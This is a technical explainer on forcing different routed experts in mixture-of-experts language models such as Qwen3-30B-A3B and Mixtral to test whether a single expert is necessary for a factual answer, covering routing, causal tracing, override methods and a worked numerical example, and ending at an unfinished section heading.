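# Forcing a different expert in mixture-of-experts language models to test whether one expert is necessary for a factual answer

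## What is a routed expert, and what does forcing a different one test?

A language model that reads the prompt "The capital of Canada is the city of" should continue with "Ottawa". In a mixture-of-experts model, every layer holds parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, the router, picks only a few of them to run for each word. Suppose a particular expert ran just before the model produced "Ottawa". The answer may have depended on that expert, or the model may have answered just as well with another in its place. To find out, a researcher can override the router, run a different expert and see whether the model still produces "Ottawa".

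The prompt comes from *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which traces it through an open model called Qwen1.5-MoE. The paper credits one expert in layer 20 with identifying Canada as the country and another in layer 21 with linking Canada to Ottawa. If that is right, replacing the second expert should stop the model from answering "Ottawa". But the paper bases these labels on an importance score, which measures how much adding a piece of an expert's output to the model's internal state raises the probability of the right word. Removing the expert is a separate experiment and can give a different result.

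### From a prompt to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Experiments on factual answers often track a narrower quantity, the logit difference. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, define it as the logit of the true answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer, the foil:

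$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{foil})$$

With "Toronto" as the foil, the model gives "Ottawa" $e^{\Delta}$ times the probability of "Toronto", so a difference of 2 means odds of about seven to one and a difference of 0 means even odds. $\Delta$ can therefore show the answer weakening before it flips. But it compares only these two answers, so it can stay positive even when "Montreal" becomes more probable than both. Lu and colleagues kept only facts whose true answer and foil are single tokens, so that one prediction gives both probabilities. One of their prompts is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the answer and "Milan" as the foil.

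The model computes its logits through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. An attention step adds information gathered from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward step adds the result of a computation on that position alone. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. In the Canada prompt, the model makes its prediction at the second "of", four words after "Canada", so attention has to carry whatever the model computes at "Canada" forward to that position.

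### The mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary, or dense, model the feed-forward step is one network that runs for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer puts $N$ parallel feed-forward networks in its place, the routed experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$. Call the residual-stream vector after the attention step $u$. The router multiplies $u$ by a learned matrix $W$, which yields one score $s_i$ per expert, and the $k$ experts with the highest scores form the set $S$. Only those run. Leaving aside some routine normalisation of the inputs, the vector that leaves the layer is

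$$h = u + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(u), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s = Wu .$$

The gate weight $g_i$ multiplies expert $i$'s output in the sum. If $k$ is 2 and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. An expert whose score falls just short contributes nothing, because the model never computes its output. The denominator includes only the chosen experts, so their weights sum to one. This rescaling is called renormalisation, and some models omit it. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, report that in OLMoE, a small open model, the chosen experts' weights add up to only about 0.4.

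All the experts in a layer would receive the same input $u$. Swapping one for another therefore changes the computation but not its input, so Athmaram and colleagues argue that a resulting change in the output can be attributed to the choice of experts. This attribution is clearest when the gate weights also stay near their usual values, because a crude override can give the intended replacement several times its normal weight.

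Models differ widely in how many experts each layer has and how many of them run for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers with 8 experts each and runs 2 per layer for each token, so a token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 per layer (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). The table adds four models that appear repeatedly in routing experiments, with figures from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026).

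| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts run per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (the first is dense) | 64 | 6 | 2 |

A Mixtral layer can select any of 28 pairs of experts, while a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer can select any of about 1.4 trillion sets of eight. "A different route" is therefore much vaguer for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the researcher has to specify which route to force.

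The last column of the table refers to shared experts, which bypass the router and run for every token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets aside a few in each layer to absorb the knowledge that every token needs and leave the routed experts free to specialise. In the formula, each shared expert adds one more term to the sum. Overriding the router does not affect these experts, so part of the layer's work continues unchanged during a forced-routing test. The Qwen team left shared experts out of Qwen3, but according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the later Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has one again, alongside 512 routed experts, of which 10 run per token.

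Mixture-of-experts models are now common. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis all used this design.

### Why a record of the route is not enough

A list of the experts that ran at the final "of" in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have 384 entries, eight for each of 48 layers. If every word of the prompt is one token, the model has run experts 3,072 times before it scores "Ottawa". The router always picks eight experts per layer, whether or not all eight are useful for that token, so most of the entries could be unrelated to Canada.

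One such reason is that the router's input vector encodes grammar, language and subject matter together. The router may select an expert at this position because a preposition follows the word "city". Ye and colleagues therefore consider correlations between routing and features of the text unsurprising, and they find that single experts respond to unrelated concepts. Jiang and colleagues looked for topic specialists in Mixtral and found that the model distributed scientific papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy texts across its experts in very similar proportions.

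Gate weights determine how much of each expert's output enters the sum, but they are an imperfect guide to what each expert contributes. In three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) compared the gate weights of the eight running experts with their contributions to recognisable features of the layer's output. The weights declined gradually from the first expert to the eighth, while a few experts made most of the contributions.

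Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that engineers use to judge which experts a model can do without, including how often an expert runs and how large its outputs are. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions per layer, they zeroed the running expert that ranked highest on each statistic, then separately the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage to the next-token prediction. With five layers per model, this gave 60 comparisons, and the statistic did not reliably predict which expert mattered more in any of them. Ranking the experts by their gate weight on the token being tested did predict this in the last layer of OLMoE, but only there, and the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations).

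Redundancy is part of the explanation. Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of the eight running experts in the OLMoE layers they tested from the first to the tenth and raise the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, which corresponds to a fall of about 8 per cent in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, removing just two experts raised it by 0.155 nats. These are averages over ordinary encyclopedia text, where few tokens require a specific fact, so a few tokens may still have depended on one expert. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that an expert was needed because it ran.

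An intervention changes the expert and holds the prompt and the trained parameters fixed, so any difference in the answer must come from that change. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave their model the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and zeroed one expert in one layer. The probability of "brain" fell from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. "Brain" is one of many reasonable continuations, so the example concerns a preference more than a fact, but recording which experts the router chose could not have measured that drop. By contrast, Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts that the router had chosen for words about religion and for clock times, and found no reliable drop beyond what removing a comparable expert caused.

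An expert is *necessary* for an answer if the model loses the answer when another expert runs in its place. This claim is always relative to the stated replacement and the stated treatment of the later layers, because changing either could change the result.

An expert's output is *sufficient* if putting it into a damaged run restores the answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, using restoration in a damaged run to test sufficiency and damage to an intact run to test necessity.

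An expert can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, and vice versa. If two experts each supply enough evidence for "Ottawa", either would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. An expert that only marks Canada as a country might be necessary but do nothing to restore the answer by itself.

### The test in four steps

Forced routing is a test of necessity. In outline it runs as follows.

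1. **Record.** Run the prompt untouched. Save the logit difference and, for each token position, the experts chosen in every layer with their gate weights. The list for one position is its expert path.
2. **Override.** Pick one layer and one critical position, the token at which the answer is thought to depend on the expert. Take the tested expert out of the chosen set there and run a replacement expert. There are several ways of doing this, and they differ in what happens to the gate weights.
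3. **Rerun.** Let the model compute the remaining layers from the altered vector. The routers in those layers may choose afresh, or the researcher may hold them to the experts recorded in the first step.
4. **Compare.** Set the new logit difference beside the old one, and check which token now comes first.

If forcing a different expert changed the difference between "Ottawa" and "Toronto" from 3 to −1, the foil, "Toronto", would have overtaken the true answer. If the difference fell only to 2.9, the replacement would have served about as well as the original expert. How much either outcome proves depends on the controls, such as whether replacing another expert at the same position reduces the difference by as much.

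Yoon and colleagues come closest to this procedure, though they were testing whether better routes exist than the ones the router picks. At one token and one layer, they replaced the whole set of chosen experts with another set of the same size, recomputed the gate weights and ran the rest of the model forward. They drew 32 alternative sets per token from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on correct solutions to mathematics problems, the probability of the actual next token, averaged over the alternatives, was above 90 per cent at 78.7 per cent of positions. The alternative sets could share experts with the original, and mathematical text is not factual recall. Even so, answers ordinarily appear to survive a changed route, so a lost answer needs explaining.

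The procedure has no settled name. Yoon and colleagues use the term "counterfactual routing", Ternovtsii and Bilak "knockout", Athmaram and colleagues "steering", and Lu and colleagues "expert-level activation patching". These terms cover different operations. For instance, zeroing an expert removes its output, while forcing a different expert replaces that output with another. Comparing two results therefore requires checking what each experiment changed and what it left free to vary.

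### Causal tracing, the parent method

All of this work builds on causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced for dense models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first, clean run, the model answered "Seattle", and they saved every internal state. In the second, corrupted run, they added random noise to the numerical codes of the subject's tokens, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they repeated the corrupted run but restored one saved state, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

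Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward steps recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In the Canada prompt, the corresponding place would be the middle layers at "Canada", well before the position where the model makes its prediction.

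Causal tracing restores a component, so it gives evidence about sufficiency, whereas forced routing disturbs a run that was going well to test whether an expert is necessary. In a dense model, causal tracing only had to locate a layer and a token, because each layer has just one feed-forward network. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the feed-forward output at each layer and token is a weighted sum of eight experts' outputs. Restoring that sum restores all eight contributions at once, so, as Lu and colleagues point out, we can't tell from a recovered answer whether it came from one expert or from the set.

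## Which experts, at which token, should be tested?

Before forcing a different expert, the researcher has to record the original expert path. A short piece of code attached to each router saves the scores of all the experts, which ones were chosen, and their gate weights at every token position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this produces 6,144 scores per position (128 in each of 48 layers), of which only 384 belong to experts that ran. The other scores are useful because they show how close the highest-scoring unchosen expert in each layer came to being chosen.

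The model's output can't replace this log. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Router Drift Control* that if two experts would give the same output for a token and have the same gate weight, the model's probabilities are the same whichever one runs. An unchanged probability for "Ottawa" therefore doesn't prove that the same experts produced it.

### Checks before the first swap

The model has to know the fact. Lu and colleagues kept a fact only if the logit difference in the untouched run was at least 1, which makes the true answer at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil. They also required that adding noise to the subject's name lower the difference by at least 0.5, which removes prompts that the model can answer largely without the name. To collect 256 usable facts from CounterFact, a large set of factual prompts, they went through 390 records for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 581 for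 Mixtral. A stricter filter would also require the true answer to rank first. The size of the true answer's lead also affects the later result, because any small disturbance can reverse a narrow lead, while a wide lead can survive the loss of an expert that contributed.

The route should also stay the same when the researcher reruns the prompt, but this isn't guaranteed. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which expert the router chooses if two are nearly tied for the last place. If the eighth-highest score exceeds the ninth by a gap $\gamma$, the chosen set stays the same as long as every score moves by less than $\gamma/2$. This condition offers no protection when $\gamma$ is close to zero. *ReMoE* (2026) proves a condition of this kind for the router's probabilities.

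Near-ties seem to be more common in models with many small experts. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small models repeatedly from the same starting point, changing little more than the order in which numbers were added. Early in training, the routing decisions that differed between runs were almost all near-ties, with a gap below 1 per cent of the spread of the scores. These made up 2.7 per cent of decisions in a model with 8 experts per layer and 23 per cent in one with 64. The models had at most 117 million parameters, so the percentages may differ in larger ones.

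Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B differs between two programs. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, a program for running language models, and then passed the text through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system that can obtain the chosen experts from SGLang, gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in the other. A researcher who logged the experts in the first program and tried to replace expert 7 in the second would be trying to replace an expert that had not run there.

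Using one program throughout removes this mismatch, but some variation can remain. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces it mainly to batch size, the number of prompts processed together. A different batch size can change the order of additions and therefore the result, whereas an identical batch gives identical results. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

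Running many expert swaps in one batch saves time, but if the untouched prompt runs alone, part of the measured effect could come from the difference in batch size. One safeguard is to include an untouched copy of the prompt in every batch and use it as the baseline.

Compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer changes its routes much more. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), compression to 4 bits per parameter changed the set of chosen experts at 40 to 57 per cent of the combinations of layer and position, even though the routers kept their original precision. Routing accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the resulting changes in the predicted token, but a path logged on the full model is still unsafe to use on a compressed copy.

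### The number of possible swaps

At one token position, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 384 experts, and each has 120 unselected experts in its layer that could take its place. Testing every single swap therefore takes

$$48 \times 8 \times (128 - 8) = 46{,}080$$

runs, for one position in one prompt. Repeating this for 256 facts would take 11.8 million. Mixtral runs two experts in each of 32 layers and has six alternatives to each, so the same search needs only 384 runs per position and is quite feasible.

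Testing every expert also produces false positives. If none of the 384 experts had an effect and the researcher tested each across many facts at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 19 would still look significant.

A search in stages takes far fewer runs. It can disturb each of the 48 layers once, then each of the 8 active experts in the most sensitive layer, and then try all 120 replacements for one of those experts, for a total of 176 runs. But it can miss an important expert in a layer that looks unimportant as a whole, a limitation Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their own two-stage design.

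### Choosing the token position

In the Canada prompt, the main candidates are "Canada" and the final "of". If a subject's name has several tokens, researchers usually test the last one, because each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "Space Needle", "Needle" is the first position where the whole name is available.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, compared the two positions in four dense models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came in pairs, such as one asking for the capital of France and one asking for the capital of Japan. Agarwal copied the internal state at one position from the Japan prompt into the France prompt and checked whether the answer became "Tokyo". In early and middle layers, this worked in 90 to 100 per cent of cases at the country's name and about 2 per cent at the final token. In late layers, it worked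 in 2 to 4 per cent of cases at the country's name and 88 to 97 per cent at the final token. The changeover came around layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, but not until layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

The researcher therefore has to choose the position and the layer together. An override at "Canada" makes most sense in the early and middle layers. In the last layer it cannot affect "Ottawa", because no later attention step carries the altered vector to the final position. Swapping an expert there should leave the answer's logits unchanged, so this is a useful test of the code.

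At the final token, the likely role of an expert changes with depth. Agarwal also copied states between prompts that asked different things about the same country. Copying a state from a prompt about France's language into a prompt about its capital could change the answer to "French". Transfers of this kind began 10 to 16 layers earlier than transfers that changed the country. At the final "of", an expert in a middle layer may therefore help determine that the answer should be a capital, and a later one may affect which capital the model gives. However, Agarwal copied whole states in dense models, so the experiments show where the information is but not whether feed-forward steps put it there.

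*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompts that contain a date. Cutting off the subject's tokens from the date harmed the prediction, as did cutting off the final position in later layers. Cutting off the words that express the relation, such as "capital of" in the Canada prompt, did little harm.

Swapping experts changes only the feed-forward step, so it also matters how much attention contributes at each position. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, early feed-forward steps contributed heavily, consistent with Meng and colleagues' earlier results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a related DeepSeek model, early attention steps contributed more. Those models are dense,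 but if Qwen3-30B-A3B works the same way, swapping an expert at "Canada" could leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies heavily on that token.

The evidence on feed-forward steps at the final token also varies between models. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 mainly attention extracts the requested fact at that token, while feed-forward steps extract it at a substantially lower rate of 31.3 per cent. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that feed-forward steps play a prominent role in two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM.

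The tokens of the answer itself are a third option, but only for longer answers. If a model splits "Ottawa" into two tokens, an override at the first can affect only the second, and the first token has already largely determined the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) treats the first answer token as the precise target in short factual questions, and the model predicts that token at the end of the prompt. Answer tokens are more useful to test when a question has several correct answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that the model then uses both the subject and the answers it has already given. An override at an earlier answer could test whether an expert helps the model avoid repeating that answer.

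For a single-token answer, the final prompt token is the simplest place to intervene, because the override affects no other position before the model answers. An override at the subject's name, such as "Canada", can affect every later token through attention. Lu and colleagues intervened on experts only at the final position, so their results do not cover experts that act on the subject's name.

### Choosing the layer and checking it on new facts

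To choose a layer, researchers run a layer sweep, repeating the same intervention in each layer and comparing the average effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak zeroed the expert with the largest gate weight in one layer at a time. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which summarises how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed. The average was highest in layer 0 (0.232), followed by layer 6 (0.162). But damage in the first layer can disturb everything after it, so a large divergence there is weak evidence about any particular fact. The logit difference is a better measure of the effect on a particular fact.

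Lu and colleagues used the logit difference, but their sweep restored each layer's intact output in a damaged run. This method finds layers whose output is enough to recover part of the answer. A sweep that replaces experts in an intact run could select a different layer.

Either kind of sweep favours layers that happened to do well on the facts used. Lu and colleagues therefore used 128 discovery facts per model to choose the layer and expert, then tested the same choices on 128 validation facts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 ranked first on both sets. In Mixtral, layer 19 ranked first on the discovery facts but layer 21 did slightly better on the validation facts, so Lu and colleagues describe layer 19 as part of a broader band.

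An expert can also have a high average effect by luck if the router chose it for only one or two discovery facts. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that ran for at least 64 of the 128 discovery facts, and chose the one with the highest average effect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they repeated the selection with five random splits and five thresholds, from 32 to 96 facts, and got the same expert all 25 times. They also left out whole types of question while choosing, and again got the same expert in all five rounds. This second check is more demanding because random halves contain much the same kinds of question. However, both checks reused the original 256 facts and kept the layer fixed.

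The threshold would exclude an expert that mattered only for facts about Canada, because it would never run often enough to qualify. For a single fact, a researcher could instead choose the expert using some wordings of the prompt and test it on others.

### Can gate weight or frequency of use pick the expert?

The search would be much shorter if the routing log already showed which expert mattered. Engmann and colleagues found no reliable guide among their four statistics when they compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked running experts in three models. Besides frequency of use and size of output, the statistics were an expert's average gate weight when it ran and how much its output varied. They measured damage as the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token. If a statistic is a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should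 tend to raise the loss more than removing the lowest-ranked one. Cohen's $d$ expresses the size of this tendency:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } (\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}{\text{standard deviation of } (\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}$$

All 60 values of $d$ were below 0.23, and their signs changed from layer to layer. Testing 20 combinations of statistic and layer per model makes chance findings more likely, so Engmann and colleagues lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. They also required each result to pass the Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the usual t-test. None of the 60 results passed both tests. The closest was the variation in output in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE ($d = 0.222$), which passed the t-test but not the Wilcoxon test ($p = 0.036$).

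A negative result could mean that 200 positions are too few. Ranking experts by gate weight at the token under test served as a control for this. That ranking gave one positive result, in the last layer of OLMoE, with a $d$ of 0.231 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37; t-test $p$ = 0.0013). If the differences were normally distributed, removing the expert with the highest gate weight would do more damage than removing the one with the lowest at only about 59 per cent of positions.

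The control is also less decisive than Engmann and colleagues suggest. Its Wilcoxon $p$ was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for that expert, so it would also fail a strict version of the two-test rule. The $d$ of 0.231 is close to the 0.222 they dismissed as noise. On this evidence, gate weight is at best a weak guide to which experts to test.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger gate weights tended to move the residual stream further in every layer tested, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. But a large movement may not change the next token. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested a model that runs eight experts at a time. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 50 per cent, while choosing the eight experts at random raised it by 1,667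 per cent. The model depended more on which experts ran than on their exact weights, though neither figure measures the effect of swapping a single expert.

The redundancy in OLMoE's earlier layers helps explain why the four statistics performed so poorly. Engmann and colleagues measured this redundancy at 500 positions in each of six layers by progressively zeroing the active experts, starting with the one with the highest gate weight. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, with layers numbered from 0.

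| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing almost any expert therefore looks harmless in the tested layers up to layer 9, however the expert is chosen. At layer 15, the 0.431-nat rise in loss corresponds to a fall of about 35 per cent in the probability of the correct next token. With seven experts removed, the median rise at that layer was still below 0.02 nats, but at the worst-affected 5 per cent of positions the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fourteenth or less.

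Those few positions matter most for forced routing, but the audit does not show whether they involve facts. The audit used text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a statistic that fails on that text could still identify the right expert for "Ottawa". The confidence intervals also extend about 0.14 on either side of each $d$, so modest effects remain possible. All three models run at most an eighth of their routed experts for each token, so Mixtral, which runs a quarter, may behave differently.

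It may work better to rank experts by how much each one's output directly raises the logit of the answer. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) ranked OLMoE's experts this way for chosen target words. One test sentence was "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the relevant expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". On prompts written for other experts, the tested experts rarely ran and contributed almost nothing. This ranking needs only one run of the unmodified model, but it ignores how later layers use an expert's output. It therefore suits late layers at the final token and does not work at "Canada", where the model is not predicting the answer. Researchers have also looked for candidates by comparing routes across languages. A shortlist saves the most work before the researcher has chosen a layer. Once the layer and position are fixed, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs only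 eight experts there, so testing all of them takes eight runs for each way of choosing a replacement.

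## How is a different expert put in place of the chosen one?

After choosing a layer, a position and an expert to test, the researcher can leave that expert's slot empty, let the router's next choice fill it, or pick a specific replacement. On the same prompt, these options can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the expert is necessary.

Five overrides cover most of what researchers do. All of them change only the sum that the routed experts add to the residual stream, which for a chosen set $S$ is

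$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(u).$$

Below, $a$ is the tested expert, $r$ is a replacement expert, and a prime marks a quantity after the override.

### The five overrides

*Plain removal* deletes the tested expert's term and leaves the other weights as they were:

$$y' = y - g_a E_a(u).$$

Removing an expert without replacing it tests how much the answer depends on that expert's contribution. Lu and colleagues define this contribution as the layer's output with the expert minus the output without it. They remove the expert without adding another or rescaling the remaining weights. This makes the routed sum unusual, because if the removed expert $a$ had a gate weight of 0.73, the remaining weights add up to only 0.27.

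*Renormalised removal* deletes the same term and scales up the remaining experts until their weights again sum to one:

$$y' = \frac{1}{1-g_a} \sum_{i \in S,\; i \neq a} g_i\, E_i(u).$$

Removing an expert and scaling up the weights of the other chosen experts tests whether they can produce the answer without it. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, set an expert's weight to zero, divide its share among the remaining experts in proportion to their weights, and record how much the loss rises on tokens that the model finds hard to predict. It is unclear from their formula whether an expert that the router did not choose may replace the removed one. The scaling can be large. In Mixtral, which runs two experts per layer, the remaining expert's weight becomes 1 whatever it was before. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing an expert with a weight of 0.2 multiplies the other seven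 weights by 1.25. Any change in the answer therefore reflects both the removal of one expert and the amplification of the others.

*Suppression* pushes the tested expert's router score below every other score and lets the selection run again, so that the runner-up, the highest-scoring expert outside the original set, enters:

$$s'_a = \min_j s_j - \epsilon, \qquad S' = \text{the } k \text{ highest in } s', \qquad g'_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S'} e^{s_j}} .$$

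Of the five methods, this one comes closest to testing what the model would do at that point if the expert were unavailable. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) applies it to Qwen3-30B-A3B and to GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, by setting the expert's score equal to the lowest in the layer. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026), which suppresses experts to shorten a model's reasoning, sets the score a small margin $\epsilon$ below the lowest to rule out a tie. The exact value makes no difference if the model renormalises, because an expert outside the chosen set does not affect the weights.

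The runner-up never gets more weight than the tested expert had. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) proves this for any number of removed experts. The remaining experts keep their scores, and the runner-up's score is no higher than that of the expert it replaces, so its share of the total cannot be larger. Suppression therefore shifts weight towards the remaining experts, though less than renormalised removal does.

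*Named replacement* puts a particular expert in the tested expert's place at the old gate weight:

$$y' = y + g_a \bigl( E_r(u) - E_a(u) \bigr).$$

Here every gate weight stays the same and only the function computed at that place changes, which tests whether $r$ can do what $a$ did. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. At the final prompt position, they replaced the active expert ranked first, fourth or eighth by router score with each of the 16 highest-scoring inactive experts, for 48 possible swaps in each of three layers. But they let the model recompute the gate weights, so a replacement with a low score also received a low weight.

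To keep the old weight, the researcher can swap the router scores of $a$ and $r$ before the selection. The layer still has the same set of scores, so $r$ takes both the place and the weight of $a$. This works even in a model that does not renormalise, as long as its router selects and weights experts by their scores alone.

*Whole-set replacement* discards the router's choice and runs a set $R$ of the same size, with weights computed from the original scores of its members:

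$$y' = \sum_{i \in R} g'_i\, E_i(u), \qquad g'_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j}} .$$

Yoon and colleagues drew alternative sets of experts by adding random noise to the router's 32 highest scores and taking the top $k$ again, so experts with high scores were more likely to appear. This tests whether the answer depends on the choice of set, but it can't isolate the effect of one expert because several may change at once.

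Many steering experiments instead raise an expert's score until it enters the chosen set. This displaces the chosen expert with the lowest score, which may not be the one being tested. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats forcing an expert in as a stronger intervention than suppressing one, because forcing fills one of the few active places, while suppression only removes one option among many. To replace $a$ with $r$ by editing scores, the researcher has to suppress $a$ and force $r$ in.

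### One example through all five

In an invented example, a layer has four experts and the router runs two of them. Each expert's contribution is the amount it would add to the logit difference between the true answer and the foil if its gate weight were 1.

| Expert | Router score | Contribution at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +4 |
| B | 1.0 | +1 |
| C | 0.5 | +2 |
| D | −1.0 | −1 |

The rest of the model contributes −1.5. Suppose that this is the last layer, so that no later layer reacts to the change, and that contributions simply add up. The router picks A and B, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the logit difference is

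$$0.731 \times 4 + 0.269 \times 1 - 1.5 = +1.69 .$$

For the whole-set override, let C and D run. Their scores give weights of $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{-1}) = 0.818$ and 0.182, so the result is

$$0.818 \times 2 + 0.182 \times (-1) - 1.5 = -0.05 .$$

The other overrides work the same way.

| Override | Experts that run, with weights | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.73, B 0.27 | +1.69 |
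| Plain removal of A | B 0.27 | −1.23 |
| Renormalised removal of A | B 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Suppression of A | B 0.62, C 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Named replacement of A by C | C 0.73, B 0.27 | +0.23 |
| Named replacement of A by D | D 0.73, B 0.27 | −1.96 |
| Whole-set replacement | C 0.82, D 0.18 | −0.05 |

A looks necessary in every row except the one where C takes over A's weight and the true answer stays ahead of the foil. Suppression runs the same two experts, B and C, but the foil comes out ahead because C gets a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.73. Whether A looks necessary here therefore depends on how the gate weights are set, which has nothing to do with what A computes.

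The choice of replacement matters even more. Replacing A with D gives a worse result than leaving A's place empty (−1.96 against −1.23), because D itself favours the foil. D causes part of that drop, so attributing all of it to the loss of A would overstate A's role. If the model recomputed the weights, as in the swaps by Xu and colleagues, D's low score would give it a weight of only 0.12 and the result would be −0.74.

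A larger intervention does not always reduce the logit difference more. The whole-set override removes B as well as A, but the logit difference falls slightly less than it does under suppression, because C now has most of the weight.

The researcher should report both the replacement expert and the weights of the experts that ran. Suppression and named replacement are useful together because suppression follows the router's ranking, while named replacement holds the weights constant.

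### Models that do not renormalise

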